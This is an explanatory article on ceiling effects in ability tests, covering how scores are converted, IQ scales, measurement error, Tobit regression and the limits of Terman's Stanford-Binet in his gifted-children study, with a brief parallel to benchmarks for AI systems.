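# Ceiling effects and out-of-level testing: measuring exceptional human ability and AI systems beyond the range of existing tests

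## How an ability test turns answers into a score

A ceiling effect is the loss of information about high scorers that occurs when a test has too few hard questions, or when the table that converts its answers into scores stops too low. Two people of very different ability can then get the same top score. Psychologists ran into the problem early in the twentieth century, when Lewis Terman of Stanford University set out to study gifted children. They have since tried three remedies: giving able children a test made for older ones (out-of-level testing), adding higher scores to the tables of existing tests, and writing new tests for very rare levels of ability. Developers of AI systems now have a similar problem with benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks they use to score their models. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Measurement Science Roadmap* that both fields infer a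 hidden ability from answers to a set of items (single questions or tasks).

Each remedy changes something between the answers and the reported score, so it is worth going through that conversion once in detail.

### One child's answers

The Wechsler scales are intelligence tests, with separate versions for adults and children, that an examiner gives to one person at a time. The scores show how far a person is above or below the average for their age, which is set at 100. The first Wechsler scale was for adults. In *The Measurement of Adult Intelligence*, Wechsler (1939) made the first attempt at an intelligence scale specifically for them, when most tests in use had no standards for anyone over 18. The current children's version, the WISC-V, covers ages 6 years 0 months to 16 years 11 months, according to the test summary *Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children Fifth Edition*.

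Pearson's sample *Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children-Fifth Edition Score Report* (2014) gives the results of a third-grade boy aged 8 years 10 months. On Similarities, a subtest in which the child explains what two things have in common, he earned 25 of 46 possible points. This total is his raw score, and it means very little alone, because whether it is good or poor depends on how hard the questions are and how old the child is.

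The missing comparison comes from the norm group, a sample of people whom the publisher tests beforehand and whose results are used to interpret everyone else's raw scores. For the WISC-V it numbered 2,200 children, about 200 for each year of age. Publishers then draw up a separate conversion table for each narrow age band. The WISC-V tables in *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) use four-month bands. In those tables, 30 points on Similarities earn a child who has just turned six a scaled score of 19, which is very high, while a child of the boy's age needs 37 points for the same score.

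The boy's 25 points convert to a scaled score of 12, which puts him at the 75th percentile, meaning that 75% of the comparison group, children his age, scored the same as he did or lower. Scaled scores on Wechsler subtests have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. It is roughly the distance of a typical score from the average, or exactly the square root of the average squared distance.

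A percentile and a scaled score describe the same position in the norm group, and the normal curve links them. On this symmetrical, bell-shaped curve, about 68 per cent of people lie within one standard deviation of the average and about 95 per cent within two. The point with 75 per cent of people below it is 0.67 standard deviations above the average. On a scale with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, that is a score of 12 (10 + 0.67 × 3). Publishers build the whole conversion table in roughly this way. For each raw score, they find the share of the norm group that scored at or below it, then assign the scaled score with the same share below it on the curve. They also smooth out bumps caused by small samples.

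So the bell shape of the reported scores is partly the publisher's doing. The raw scores may follow some other shape.

The boy's Full Scale IQ is based on seven subtests. His scaled scores on these were 12, 10, 12, 8, 10, 7 and 8, which add up to 67. A child with average scores on all seven would have 70. A second table, also drawn from the norm group, converts the boy's sum to an IQ of 97, at the 42nd percentile.

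This second step can produce a combined score that is further from average than the subtest scores behind it. The boy got a 7 on each of two memory subtests, which is one standard deviation below average, at the 16th percentile. His Working Memory score, which combines the two, was 82, which is 1.2 standard deviations below average, at the 12th percentile. The combined score is rarer because fewer children do badly on both subtests than on either one. In the same way, a child can reach a very rare high total with subtest scores that are each less rare.

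### A score that ignores age

The SAT is a US college admission test for students in grades 11 and 12, according to College Board's *Understanding Scores* (2025). It has two sections, one on reading and writing and one on mathematics. Each is scored from 200 to 800, for a total between 400 and 1600. (Older versions had a mathematical and a verbal part, which researchers abbreviate as SAT-M and SAT-V.) The current test is adaptive, so a student who does well on the first half of a section gets a harder second half. College Board scores it with item response theory, a family of models in which a score depends on which questions a student answered correctly as well as how many.

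Unlike the Wechsler tables, the SAT's conversion does not depend on the student's age, so a 12-year-old and a 17-year-old who give the same answers to the same questions get the same score. College Board also uses a common scale for the SAT and its tests for younger grades. A score of 500 in mathematics is meant to represent the same level of achievement on the test for grades 8 and 9 as on the SAT.

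A percentile's meaning depends on who is in the comparison group. College Board's sample student is in grade 11, but her percentiles compare her only with twelfth-graders who took the SAT in the previous three years. The 75th percentile on the SAT therefore refers to a quite different group from the 75th percentile on the WISC-V.

### Mental age and the two kinds of IQ

IQ was originally a quotient, mental age divided by actual age. Terman used it to score the Stanford-Binet, his 1916 revision of a French scale by Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon. The test was mainly for schoolchildren, although it ran from age three up to a group of questions for "superior adults". Its modern editions compare people with their age group, as the Wechsler scales do.

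Mental age is the age whose typical performance a person matches. In *The Measurement of Intelligence*, Terman (1916) grouped his short tests by year, placing each at the age where 60 to 70 per cent of unselected children passed it. Each group from year III to year X had six tests, each worth two months. The examiner found the highest group in which the child passed every test, gave credit for all the years through that one, and added the months earned in higher groups.

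In one of his worked examples, a child passes all six tests for year VI, five for year VII, three for year VIII, two for year IX and one for year X. The child starts with five years of credit for groups I to V. The tests passed for years VI to X add 12, 10, 6, 4 and 2 months, or 34 months in all, which gives a mental age of 7 years 10 months.

How impressive a mental age is depends on the child's actual age. The psychologist William Stern, in *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence*, distinguished mental age, the level a child has reached so far, from the intelligence quotient, which relates that level to the child's actual age. The ratio IQ is mental age divided by actual age, times 100. Terman's book includes a child, E. M., who was 6 years 11 months old (83 months) and had a mental age of 10 years (120 months). E. M.'s ratio IQ was therefore 120 / 83 × 100, or about 145.

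Terman divided mental age by chronological age, rather than subtracting one from the other, because he expected the quotient to stay about the same as a child grew. He argued that a child who is one year behind at age three will probably be two years behind at six and four years behind at twelve, which gives a quotient of about 67 at each age. He also reported that children he retested after two to five years kept roughly the same quotient.

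Ratio IQ doesn't work well for adults. Scores on Terman's tests rose little after age 15 or 16, so an ordinary person's ratio IQ would fall steadily as they got older. Terman therefore adopted the convention of treating everyone over 16 as exactly 16. An 18-year-old and a 60-year-old who both had a mental age of 12 would each get 12 ÷ 16 × 100, or 75.

The deviation IQ replaced the ratio IQ because it does not require a mental age, so it works for adults as well as children, and because a given score marks the same standing in every age group. It measures how many standard deviations a person is from the average of their age group, on a scale with an average of 100 and, on most current tests, a standard deviation of 15. Suppose ten-year-olds average 50 raw points on a test, with a standard deviation of 8. A ten-year-old who scores 66 is 16 points, or two standard deviations, above average,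 and has an IQ of 100 + 2 × 15 = 130.

The two numbers measure different things, though they share a name and an average and people often compare them as if they were the same. E. M.'s 145 meant a mental age 45 per cent above actual age, whereas a deviation IQ of 145 shows where a child ranks among children of the same age.

Both depend on a representative sample. Terman's results for children aged 5 to 14 centred near 100, but his 15-year-olds centred on 90 and his 16-year-olds on 80, because the teenagers he could still find in the lower schools were those who had fallen behind. He left them out of his distribution. If he had used them as the norm group, an ordinary 16-year-old would have scored well above average.

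### The error in a score

The boy with the IQ of 97 would probably not get exactly 97 if he took the test again. He might guess better, sleep worse the night before, or get a question about something he had recently read. Testers describe this variation with two related quantities.

Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them, with the remainder due to chance. It runs from 0 to 1. The standard error of measurement turns it into points: it is the typical size of the chance part of one person's score. The formula connecting them is

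standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability).

Pearson gives a standard error of 3.00 for the boy's Full Scale IQ. With a standard deviation of 15, this implies a reliability of 0.96. His Processing Speed score, which comes from two short subtests, has a standard error of 5.61, which implies a reliability of about 0.86. The Full Scale score is more reliable because it uses more answers, so chance errors cancel out more.

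The report then puts a range around each score. For the Full Scale IQ, the 95 per cent interval is 91 to 103, about two standard errors each way. For the lower Working Memory score of 82, the interval is 76 to 91, which reaches six points down and nine points up. The interval is uneven because a score far from average is more likely than one near it to be partly due to chance. The best estimate of the person's true level is therefore a little closer to the average than the score itself, and the interval centres on that estimate. For high scores, the estimate is lower than the score. With a reliability of 0.96, the best estimate for a child who scores 145 is about 143.

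*Understanding SAT Scores*, the College Board's guide to the earlier paper test, gave a range of 30 points either way for a section score and 40 for the total. The total's range is smaller than the two section ranges added together, which would be 60, because bad luck in mathematics does not usually coincide with equally bad luck in reading.

Standard errors like these are usually averages over everyone in the norm group, and most of those people score near the middle, where most of the questions are. An examiner who applies the same 3-point standard error to scores of 97 and 150 is assuming that the test is equally precise at both scores.

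### How rare a high score is

Since a deviation IQ is a distance from the average in standard deviations, the normal curve gives the share of people who should reach it. With a standard deviation of 15:

| IQ | Standard deviations above average | People at or above this score |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | about 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | about 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | about 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | about 1 in 31,600 |

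The same gap in points can correspond to very different changes in rarity. Scores of 145 or higher are about 17 times rarer than scores of 130 or higher, and scores of 160 or higher are about 43 times rarer still. Whole-number percentiles don't show these differences above roughly 135, where everyone is in the top 1 per cent. Rarity also depends on the test's standard deviation. Some older tests used 16 instead of 15, which puts a score of 160 at 3.75 standard deviations above average, or about 1 in 11,300.

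All these figures assume that the normal curve holds that far from the average. Counting people gives little help in checking this, because so few score that high, and some researchers have doubts about the extremes. The scores of Terman's 905 children aged 5 to 14 formed a fairly symmetrical hump around 100, with about a third of them between 96 and 105, but his highest group, from 136 to 145, contained only five children (0.55 per cent). A century later, Raiford and colleagues report that only 16 of the 2,200 children in the WISC-V norm group had 150 or more on any of the test's composite scores, of which there are over a dozen. They add that the curve allows for one child in 20 million with a Full Scale IQ of 180 or higher. If the curve is right, a norm group of 2,200 should contain about one child with a Full Scale IQ of 150 or higher, and there is a 14 in 15 chance that it will contain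 nobody at 160 or higher.

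## What a ceiling effect is and what it does to the data

Most tests become less precise towards the top of their range because they have few questions that only the most able people can answer. A test with no such questions is the extreme case.

Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect*, describe two features of a ceiling effect, drawn from dictionaries of statistics. Scores bunch together near the maximum, where a rise in ability no longer raises the score by much. The scores also vary less than the abilities behind them, which causes problems for statistical methods that rely on that variation. Both features depend on who takes the test. A mathematics test can have a severe ceiling effect in a class of gifted pupils and hardly any in the school as a whole.

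### Too few hard questions, or too few scores

An item ceiling comes from the questions. *Combatting Ceiling Effects* (Hujar, 2022) describes one in North Carolina's end-of-grade tests. The state told its question writers to make a quarter of the questions easy (more than 70 per cent of pupils would get them right), half medium (50 to 60 per cent) and a quarter hard (20 to 30 per cent). Even the hard questions cover only material for that grade. They help to separate a pupil at the 80th percentile from one at the 60th, but pupils at the 97th and the 99.9th will both get most of them right.

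A norm ceiling comes from the table that converts points to scaled scores. On the WISC-V's Similarities subtest, a child who has just turned six needs only 30 of the 46 points for a scaled score of 19, the highest in the ordinary tables. Children of that age with 32 and 44 points therefore get the same scaled score.

The difference between those two children is still on the record form, so a publisher can recover it by adding higher scores to the table. A new table couldn't distinguish two North Carolina pupils who both answered everything correctly, because their papers are identical. A single subtest can have both problems at different ages. Because older children need more points for the same scaled score, a bright six-year-old tends to reach the highest scaled score with questions still left, while a bright sixteen-year-old tends to run out of questions first.

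### When people really are alike

Many people getting the top score doesn't prove that a test has a ceiling, because sometimes they are equally good. Nearly every literate adult can name all 26 letters of the alphabet, and a harder test of letter names wouldn't separate them, because there is nothing more to know.

*Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression with ceiling or floor data* (Wang and Li, 2025) makes the same distinction for learning experiments, where people may practise until they stop improving. It treats that plateau as a person's true value, whereas a score at a ceiling shows only that the true value is at least that high.

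A histogram looks much the same whether top scorers tied because of the test's ceiling or because they reached a real limit of the ability, so a researcher needs other evidence, most directly a harder test of the same ability. If people who tied on the original test spread out on the harder one, and rank in roughly the same order when they retake it, the original test's ceiling caused the tie. If they differ only by chance, they had probably reached a real limit.

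### The Rasch model and the precision of a score

The simplest item response model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, shows how a ceiling takes away precision. It places people and questions on one scale, so that a person has an ability and a question has a difficulty in the same units. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

chance correct = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

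A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 0.50 chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 0.73 for a person one unit above that difficulty and 0.98 for a person four units above it.

If p is the chance of a correct answer, a question contributes p × (1 − p) to the test information, which is the sum of these contributions over all the questions. The same quantity is the slope of the curve relating the chance of success to ability. It is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.50. At p = 0.98 it is below 0.02, because an able person and a slightly abler one will both almost certainly succeed.

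The standard error of the ability estimate is 1/√I, where I is the test information. A person's number of correct answers varies by chance with a standard deviation of √I, and near that person's level one extra unit of ability adds about I correct answers. A chance variation of √I answers therefore corresponds to √I / I, or 1/√I, units of ability.

Suppose two people, with abilities of 4 and 5, each take two 40-question tests. Every question on one test has a difficulty of 0, and every question on the other has a difficulty of 4.

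| | Ability 4 | Ability 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 0: expected score | 39.3 | 39.7 |
| Difficulty 0: standard error of ability | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Difficulty 4: expected score | 20.0 | 29.2 |
| Difficulty 4: standard error of ability | 0.32 | 0.36 |

On the easier test, the two people's expected scores differ by less than half a question, and the standard errors are larger than the one-unit difference in ability. The abler person will score higher about 43 per cent of the time, tie about 45 per cent and score lower about 12 per cent. On the harder test, the abler person will score higher about 98 per cent of the time.

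Making the easier test longer is a poor solution. To measure the person with an ability of 4 as precisely as the 40 hard questions do, a tester would need about 566 questions of difficulty 0.

The average score is a poor guide to whether a test has a ceiling, because a test can be easy on average and still distinguish among people of high ability. Suppose 34 of the 40 questions have a difficulty of −3 and the other six have a difficulty of 4. A person of average ability, at 0, gets about 81 per cent right, compared with 50 per cent on the test where every question has a difficulty of 0. Yet for someone with an ability of 4, the standard error is 0.8, compared with 1.2 on the other test, because the six hard questions provide nearly all the information at that level.

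Adaptive tests use the same principle. After each answer, a computer picks a question whose difficulty is close to the person's estimated ability, because that question gives the most information. Truong and colleagues cite a reading test that needed 75 questions chosen this way to reach a reliability of 0.9, compared with 125 chosen at random. Researchers have also applied the method to AI systems. But the computer can only choose from the questions it has, so an adaptive test whose hardest question has a difficulty of 0 has the same ceiling as a paper test with the same questions.

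### Why a perfect score gives no estimate

Testers often estimate ability by maximum likelihood, choosing the ability that makes the person's answers most probable. On a 40-question test where every question has a difficulty of 0, the estimate for someone with r correct answers is the natural logarithm of r / (40 − r).

A score of 20 gives an estimate of 0, and a score of 21 gives 0.10. The steps are much larger near the top, where a score of 38 gives 2.94 and 39 gives 3.66, so one lucky guess there can raise the estimate about seven times as much as one in the middle.

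For a perfect score the formula requires dividing by zero. A person with an ability of 4 has a 48 per cent chance of getting all 40 right. At an ability of 5 the chance is 76 per cent, at 6 it is 91 per cent, and at 10 it is 99.8 per cent. A higher ability always makes a perfect score more probable, so no finite estimate is best. A perfect score therefore sets a rough lower limit on the person's ability but no upper limit.

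Publishers still have to report a number, so they adopt a convention. If they count a perfect paper as 39.5 correct, the ability estimate is 4.4. If they count it as 39.7, the estimate is 4.9. If they instead assume beforehand that abilities follow a normal curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the most probable ability is about 2.6. The person's answers are the same in each case, so the gap of more than two units comes entirely from the convention.

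### How a ceiling misleads research

Ceiling effects easily distort measurements of growth. Suppose a group of pupils improves by half a standard deviation every year, and the maximum score is 1.5 standard deviations above their starting average. If their abilities are normally distributed and every score that should exceed the maximum is recorded as the maximum, their average score rises by 0.45 standard deviations in the first year, then by 0.39, 0.30 and 0.20 in the next three. A researcher who took these figures at face value would wrongly conclude that the pupils' learning was slowing.

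Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Investigating Ceiling Effects in Longitudinal Data Analysis*, simulated growth measured on five occasions, with 10 to 40 per cent of scores at the ceiling. Standard growth models that ignored the ceiling misestimated both the amount of change and the shape of the growth curve, and led to the choice of the wrong model.

A ceiling also shrinks gaps between groups. Suppose two groups' true averages are one standard deviation apart, and the maximum score is at the stronger group's average. The gap in observed scores is 0.68. If both groups then improve by one standard deviation, the true gap stays the same but the observed gap falls to 0.32. A researcher could easily misreport this as the weaker group catching up.

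After that improvement, 84 per cent of the stronger group have full marks. Their scores have a standard deviation of 0.26, while their abilities still have a standard deviation of 1, so a very mixed group looks almost uniform. Correlations also weaken, because scores that hardly vary can't closely track anything else. If ability in this group had a correlation of 0.50 with some later achievement, the test scores would have a correlation of about 0.30 with it. If only half of the group had full marks, that correlation would be about 0.43.

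Because a ceiling can hide a real difference, researchers sometimes blame one when a difference fails to appear. Šimkovic and Träuble recount a dispute over a 2008 experiment by the psychologist Simone Schnall, in which people who had seen words about cleanliness judged moral wrongs less severely. A replication found no difference. Schnall objected that many participants in both groups had given the most extreme rating, so a difference could not show. Others reanalysed the replication by comparing ranks, leaving out the extreme ratings, and using a statistical model for ceilings, but none of these methods produced a significant effect. One critic also simulated the experiment with the ceiling and estimated a 70 to 84 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the original size. The ceiling is therefore a fairly weak explanation for the failed replication, and its presence is not evidence that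 a difference existed.

### Teachers of high-scoring pupils

Ceilings can also affect teachers' jobs. Hujar notes that many US states use growth in pupils' test scores to evaluate teachers, and that some tie pay to this growth. The usual measure is a value-added estimate, which compares pupils' scores with those predicted from their earlier results.

*How do Test Scores at the Ceiling Affect Value-Added Estimates?* (Resch and Isenberg, 2018) examines the common belief that pupils with very high scores have "no room to grow" and therefore lower the estimates of even very good teachers. The belief is at most partly right. The predicted score for a pupil who had full marks last year is based on other pupils who also had full marks, and they couldn't score any higher either. A teacher whose pupils stay near the top therefore roughly meets the prediction but can't exceed it by much, so an excellent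 teacher of top pupils can look like an adequate one.

A score at the limit of a test can still contain information about the pupil. In their 2014 working paper, *How Do Test Scores at the Floor and Ceiling Affect Value-Added Estimates?*, the same economists checked this at the bottom of the scale, using records from a large urban district. Pupils with the lowest possible score in one year also scored at or near the bottom, on average, in other years. But these scores don't show how far apart the pupils at the limit are, because a ceiling or floor removes that information.

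Value-added rankings are also sensitive to how a test is scored. *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Estimates to Test Scoring Decisions*, by Gilbert, Soland and Domingue, compared several ways of turning the same answers into test scores. The scores correlated highly, but a teacher's or school's percentile rank varied by more than 20 points on average across methods. The spread was smaller when the researchers had more complete data on individual answers.

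### How large the bias can be

Wang and Li measured the bias by simulation so that they could compare each result with a known true value. They generated "before" and "after" scores from normal distributions, for samples of 50 to 500 people. They then replaced every score above a maximum with that maximum, which they set so that 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the "before" scores reached it. Finally, they ran a paired t-test, the standard test for a change in average within one group. They repeated this process 1,000 times for each combination of settings.

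The table gives their results for samples of 100 people whose two scores had a correlation of 0.5. The last column shows how often the t-test gave a significant result when there was no change, which should be about 5 per cent of the time.

| "Before" scores at the maximum | Gain understated by, equal spread | Gain understated by, "after" spread 1.5 times as wide | False alarms with no true change, wider spread |
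|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 44% | 18% |
| 20% | 28% | 61% | 32% |
| 30% | 39% | 72% | 46% |

With equal spreads, the true gain was half a standard deviation. The measured gain fell to about 0.42 standard deviations when 10 per cent of people had reached the ceiling at the start, and to about 0.30 when 30 per cent had.

The results were much worse when the scores spread out between the two tests. More people then move far above the average and hit the maximum, which cuts off part of their gains, while the test records the full losses of people who fall far below the average. The measured average therefore drops even when average ability has not changed, by about 0.12 standard deviations in the simulations with a 10 per cent ceiling. Mental ages spread out in this way as children grow, if ratio IQs stay as constant as Terman expected.

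A larger sample reduces random error but leaves the bias in place, so the researcher becomes more certain of a wrong answer. With 500 people, a 30 per cent ceiling and a wider spread, the t-test showed a false change in 99 per cent of the runs. The two ceilings cancelled out only when the true averages and the spreads were both equal, which a researcher can't know beforehand.

In another set of simulations, Wang and Li looked at interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on the level of another, as when a course helps weak pupils more than strong ones. They simulated data with no interaction, using a predictor and an outcome with the same maximum. The correlation between the two predictors was 0.3. With 100 people and 10 per cent of the predictor's scores at the maximum, the standard analysis found an interaction in 70 per cent of the runs. The settings imply that about a quarter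 of the outcome scores were at the maximum, because the outcome varied more than the predictor did. High scorers had no room to show a benefit, so the effect looked smaller for them. A finding that a programme mainly helps weaker pupils therefore needs a check for ceiling effects before anyone acts on it.

### Repairing the statistics with Tobit regression

The economist James Tobin devised Tobit regression for data that stop at a limit. A Tobit model treats a score at the maximum as "this much or more". For each score below the maximum, the analyst uses the height of a normal curve at that score. For each score at the maximum, the analyst uses the area under the curve beyond it, which is the probability that a person's true score is at least that high. The best estimate is the curve that makes the observed scores most probable.

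Wang and Li, for example, analysed a memory test in which 96 people aged 19 to 30 heard a list of 12 words and recalled as many as they could, on several occasions. Between the last two occasions, the share who recalled all 12 rose from 33.3 to 41.7 per cent, and the average rose from 10.74 to 10.92 words. The rise in the average was not significant in a t-test (p = 0.094).

A hand calculation approximates the Tobit result. If a third of a normal curve lies above the maximum, the maximum is 0.43 standard deviations above the true average. When scores are cut off at that point, the observed average lies 0.65 standard deviations below the maximum. The observed average was 1.26 words below 12, so one standard deviation is 1.26 / 0.65, or about 1.94 words. The true average is then 0.43 × 1.94 = 0.83 words below 12, or 11.17. The same steps give 11.56 for the last occasion, a gain of 0.39. Wang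 and Li's full Tobit model gave 0.38 with a p-value of 0.045. The two p-values fall on either side of the usual 0.05 limit and aren't very different as evidence, but the estimated gain has doubled.

In their t-test simulations, Tobit models removed nearly all of the bias, and false alarms stayed close to 5 per cent. These conditions were favourable because the simulated true scores came from normal curves, as the model assumes. Wang and Li say the estimates may be less accurate when the true scores have another shape. Real data don't show the part of the curve above the maximum score, so the model estimates it from the part below. Assuming a normal curve is risky for gifted groups, because a group that a school has selected for high ability will often have a lopsided distribution.

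Hujar tested Tobit models on real pupils' scores from an adaptive test that included questions from above their grade. She imposed an artificial maximum at grade level, then compared the Tobit estimates of growth with the growth measured by the complete test. The estimates came close under certain conditions, and the models made the most difference in groups made up only of high-ability pupils. On North Carolina's own tests, where the ceiling was real, Tobit models also gave higher growth estimates, but there were no complete scores to check them against.

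The choice of method also depends on where the scores stop being accurate. A Tobit model treats every score below the maximum as unaffected by the ceiling, which suits a norm ceiling, where the table ends. An item ceiling sets in gradually. On the 40 questions of difficulty 0, people with abilities of 2, 3, 4 and 5 have expected scores of 35.2, 38.1, 39.3 and 39.7, so the scores are squeezed together well before anyone reaches 40. For such ceilings, Šimkovic and Träuble discuss models in which scores approach a maximum without reaching it. In their simulations, standard methods worked best after a transformation that stretched out the scores near the limit, but only if the transformation matched the kind of ceiling. They recommend separate studies of how a test behaves near its limit before choosing a method.

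Different models can also give very different estimates from the same data when there is a ceiling. *Mood changes of children and adolescents in dance classes* covers 4,059 ratings of students' mood after class, of which 28.8 per cent were at the top of a 7-point scale. The slope relating mood before class to mood after class was 0.28 in a multilevel model, which accounts for repeated ratings from the same student, and 0.63 in a Tobit model. The ceiling may not explain all of this difference. The Tobit model seems to have pooled all the ratings and adjusted only the standard errors, so lasting differences between cheerful and gloomy students could have raised its slope.

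*Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects*, a simulation study of health questionnaires, adds the condition that the true limit should lie just beyond the range of the scale. An exceptional child's ability may be far beyond that range. The study recommends choosing a measure without a ceiling, since good design usually helps more than later analysis.

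A Tobit model can improve an estimate of a group's average, spread or growth, but it is less useful for identifying exceptional people. Without other information about the 32 people who recalled all 12 words, it gives them all the same estimate, so it cannot rank them.

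## Terman's gifted children and the top of the Stanford-Binet

Terman's study of gifted children depended on identifying them individually, but the test he used had too few hard questions for the older ones. In 1921, with money from the Commonwealth Fund of New York, he set out to find a thousand or more children in California who were well within the top 1 per cent of the school population, and to follow them into adult life. He couldn't test all of the state's roughly 500,000 pupils in grades 1 to 8, because the blank test forms alone would have cost far more than his whole budget (Terman, 1925, *Mental and Physical Traits of a Thousand Gifted Children*). He therefore limited the main search to Los Angeles, San Francisco and three cities across the bay, and screened the pupils there in stages.

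### From 168,000 pupils to 643

In grades 3 to 8, each teacher named the one to three most intelligent pupils in the class. The teacher also named the youngest pupil and, where possible, the brightest pupil from the previous half-year's class. Terman's assistants then gave these children the National Intelligence Test, a written group test. At first they kept only those in the top 5 per cent for their age. This was too strict, so they later accepted promising children in the top 10 per cent. One seven-year-old with a Stanford-Binet IQ above 140 had reached only the 85th percentile on the group test.

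The remaining children each took a shortened Stanford-Binet alone with an examiner. Terman made two versions, including one for children of foreign parents that relied less on language. Children who reached an IQ of 130 on the short test then took the complete scale, where a child under 11 needed 140 to enter the study. In grades 1 and 2 the assistants skipped the group test, and after the first few months they just asked teachers whether any of their pupils were outstanding or unusually young.

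The search covered about 168,000 pupils. Teachers made some 20,000 nominations, which Terman thought represented about 10,000 different children. Of these pupils 649 qualified, or 1 in 258, and the parents of six refused to take part. The other 643 became the main group. (Later volumes count 661, partly because Terman added brothers and sisters who had been too young in 1921.)

The nomination forms brought in 447 of the children who qualified. Teachers had named 88 of these only as the youngest in the class and 70 only as the brightest, so picking the youngest pupil from the class register would have found slightly more of them than asking the teacher for the brightest. Terman and Oden (1947), in *The Gifted Child Grows Up*, attributed this to teachers' habit of judging pupils by achievement with little regard for age.

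The search missed some children. In Santa Barbara, a colleague collected the usual nominations and also gave the group test to every pupil in 33 classes. Terman estimated that 12 of these pupils would have met his standard and that the teachers had failed to name three of them. He concluded that the main search had found between 80 and 90 per cent of the children who could have qualified. A few children got in by luck, including one whom a messenger had brought to the examiner by mistake.

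### The highest possible IQ falls with age

The highest possible mental age on the 1916 Stanford-Binet was 19 years 6 months, or 234 months. A child who passed every test through year XIV had a mental age of 14. The scale then had six "average adult" tests, worth five months each, and six "superior adult" tests, worth six months each, so passing all twelve added 66 months.

Because the maximum mental age is fixed, the highest possible ratio IQ depends on a child's actual age. For a ten-year-old, it is 234 months / 120 months × 100, or 195. The table compares these limits with the IQ that Terman required for entry.

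| Age | Highest possible IQ | IQ needed for entry |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 244 | 140 |
| 10 | 195 | 140 |
| 11 | 177 | 139 |
| 12 | 163 | 137 |
| 12½ | 156 | 136 |
| 13½ | 144 | 132 |

The highest possible IQ at age 14 was 139, so a 14-year-old who passed every test on the scale would still have missed the standard for younger children.

The lack of room also affects children well below the limit. A ten-year-old needs a mental age of 14 for an IQ of 140 and can in principle reach it without passing any of the twelve adult tests. At 13½, the same IQ requires a mental age of almost 18 years 11 months. The child can then lose only seven months of credit, enough for one failed adult test, so a moment's inattention could determine whether the child reaches 140.

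Examiners could tell when the scale had no tests hard enough for a child. In the *Condensed Guide for the Stanford Revision of the Binet-Simon Intelligence Tests*, Terman (1920) told them to continue until they reached a year group in which the child passed nothing. If a child still passed some of the superior adult tests, they had no harder group to try, so the child's mental age was only a minimum.

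### A lower standard for older children

Terman knew that the scale scored the brightest older children too low, and his simplest remedy was to lower the entry standard for them. The required IQ fell by a point or two with each half-year of age from 11, reaching 132 for children between 13½ and 14 (see table).

This allowance was modest. Between the ages of 10 and 13½, the highest possible IQ fell by 51 points, but the entry standard fell by only eight. A child of 13½ could now fail three or four adult tests, losing up to 20 months of credit, and still qualify, while a ten-year-old could lose 66 months. Terman thought the scale was still part of the reason fewer children qualified after age 11.

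The main group had 240 children aged 10 and 11 but only 100 aged 12 and 13. We can't tell from these numbers how much the test's ceiling contributed to the drop, because most of the search took place in grades 3 to 8, and many bright 12-year-olds and nearly all the brightest 13-year-olds had already gone on to high school.

A lower entry standard also does not correct the scores of the children admitted. Two 13-year-olds with very different abilities could still have IQs only a few points apart, which was a problem because Terman wanted to compare children across ages.

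### Adding months to a mental age

He therefore drew up a correction table that added months to the mental age of any child who passed at least five of the twelve adult tests. Five passes earned three extra months, and each further pass earned three more, up to 24 months for all twelve. Suppose a child of exactly 12 passes everything through year XIV and four tests in each adult group. The child's mental age is 168 + 20 + 24 = 212 months, and the IQ is 147. The correction for eight passes adds 12 months and raises the IQ to 156.

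The method relied on the fact that children pass gradually fewer tests as the year groups get harder. The child in Terman's worked example passed six tests for year VI and only one for year X. A very able 12-year-old reaches the end of the scale while still passing some tests, so Terman wanted to estimate how much credit the child would have earned on harder ones.

By his own account, he tried various methods until he found one that "seemed satisfactory". In one early attempt, he sorted the gifted children by the highest year group in which they had passed everything and calculated the average credit they earned above that level. He used the ratio between the two to extend the scores, but the results for individual children looked very questionable. He then plotted individual children's results and found that their credit generally fell in a fairly constant ratio from one year group to the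 next. So he calculated the ratio between the credit a child earned beyond a given point and the average credit in the two year groups just before it, and after some smoothing used this ratio to produce the table.

The correction extrapolates by assuming that successes beyond the last test would have become rarer just as they did on the earlier tests. That is a reasonable guess for a child who was already failing most of the superior adult tests, but a much weaker one for a child who passed them all, because the record doesn't show where that child's failures would have begun. Such a child received 24 months whatever the true level was, so two children with perfect records still tied.

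The correction also magnified chance errors. From the fifth pass on, each adult test was in effect worth eight or nine months instead of five or six. For a 12-year-old, one lucky success on a superior adult test raised the IQ by about six points instead of about four.

These mental ages also no longer corresponded to real ages. Scores rise little after 15 or 16, so the typical 19-year-old does not have a mental age of 19. The months credited for the adult tests were a convention, chosen so that ordinary adults would score at the "average adult" level. The correction raised the maximum mental age to 21 years 6 months, extending the convention by another two years.

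### What the correction did to the group

The correction raised the average IQ of the main group from 148.3 to 151.3 and the highest score from the low 190s to about 200. The number of children below 140 fell from 72 to 22. The change was proportionally much larger at the top, where the number of children at 170 or above rose from 21 to 43, so about half of those scores depended on the correction. A normal curve with a standard deviation of 15 would predict fewer than one child at 170 or above among 168,000.

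Terman reported the share of children with a corrected IQ of 170 or more at each age:

| Age | Children | Corrected IQ of 170 or more | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 32 | 2 | 6.2% |
| 6 and 7 | 82 | 4 | 4.8% |
| 8 and 9 | 189 | 16 | 8.5% |
| 10 and 11 | 240 | 19 | 7.9% |
| 12 and 13 | 100 | 2 | 2.0% |

He took the similar shares up to age 11 as a reason to combine all the ages into one distribution. This argument depends on the correction being sound. He doesn't explain what made a correction method satisfactory, and if he preferred one that gave similar results at different ages, the similarity is no evidence that the corrected scores were right.

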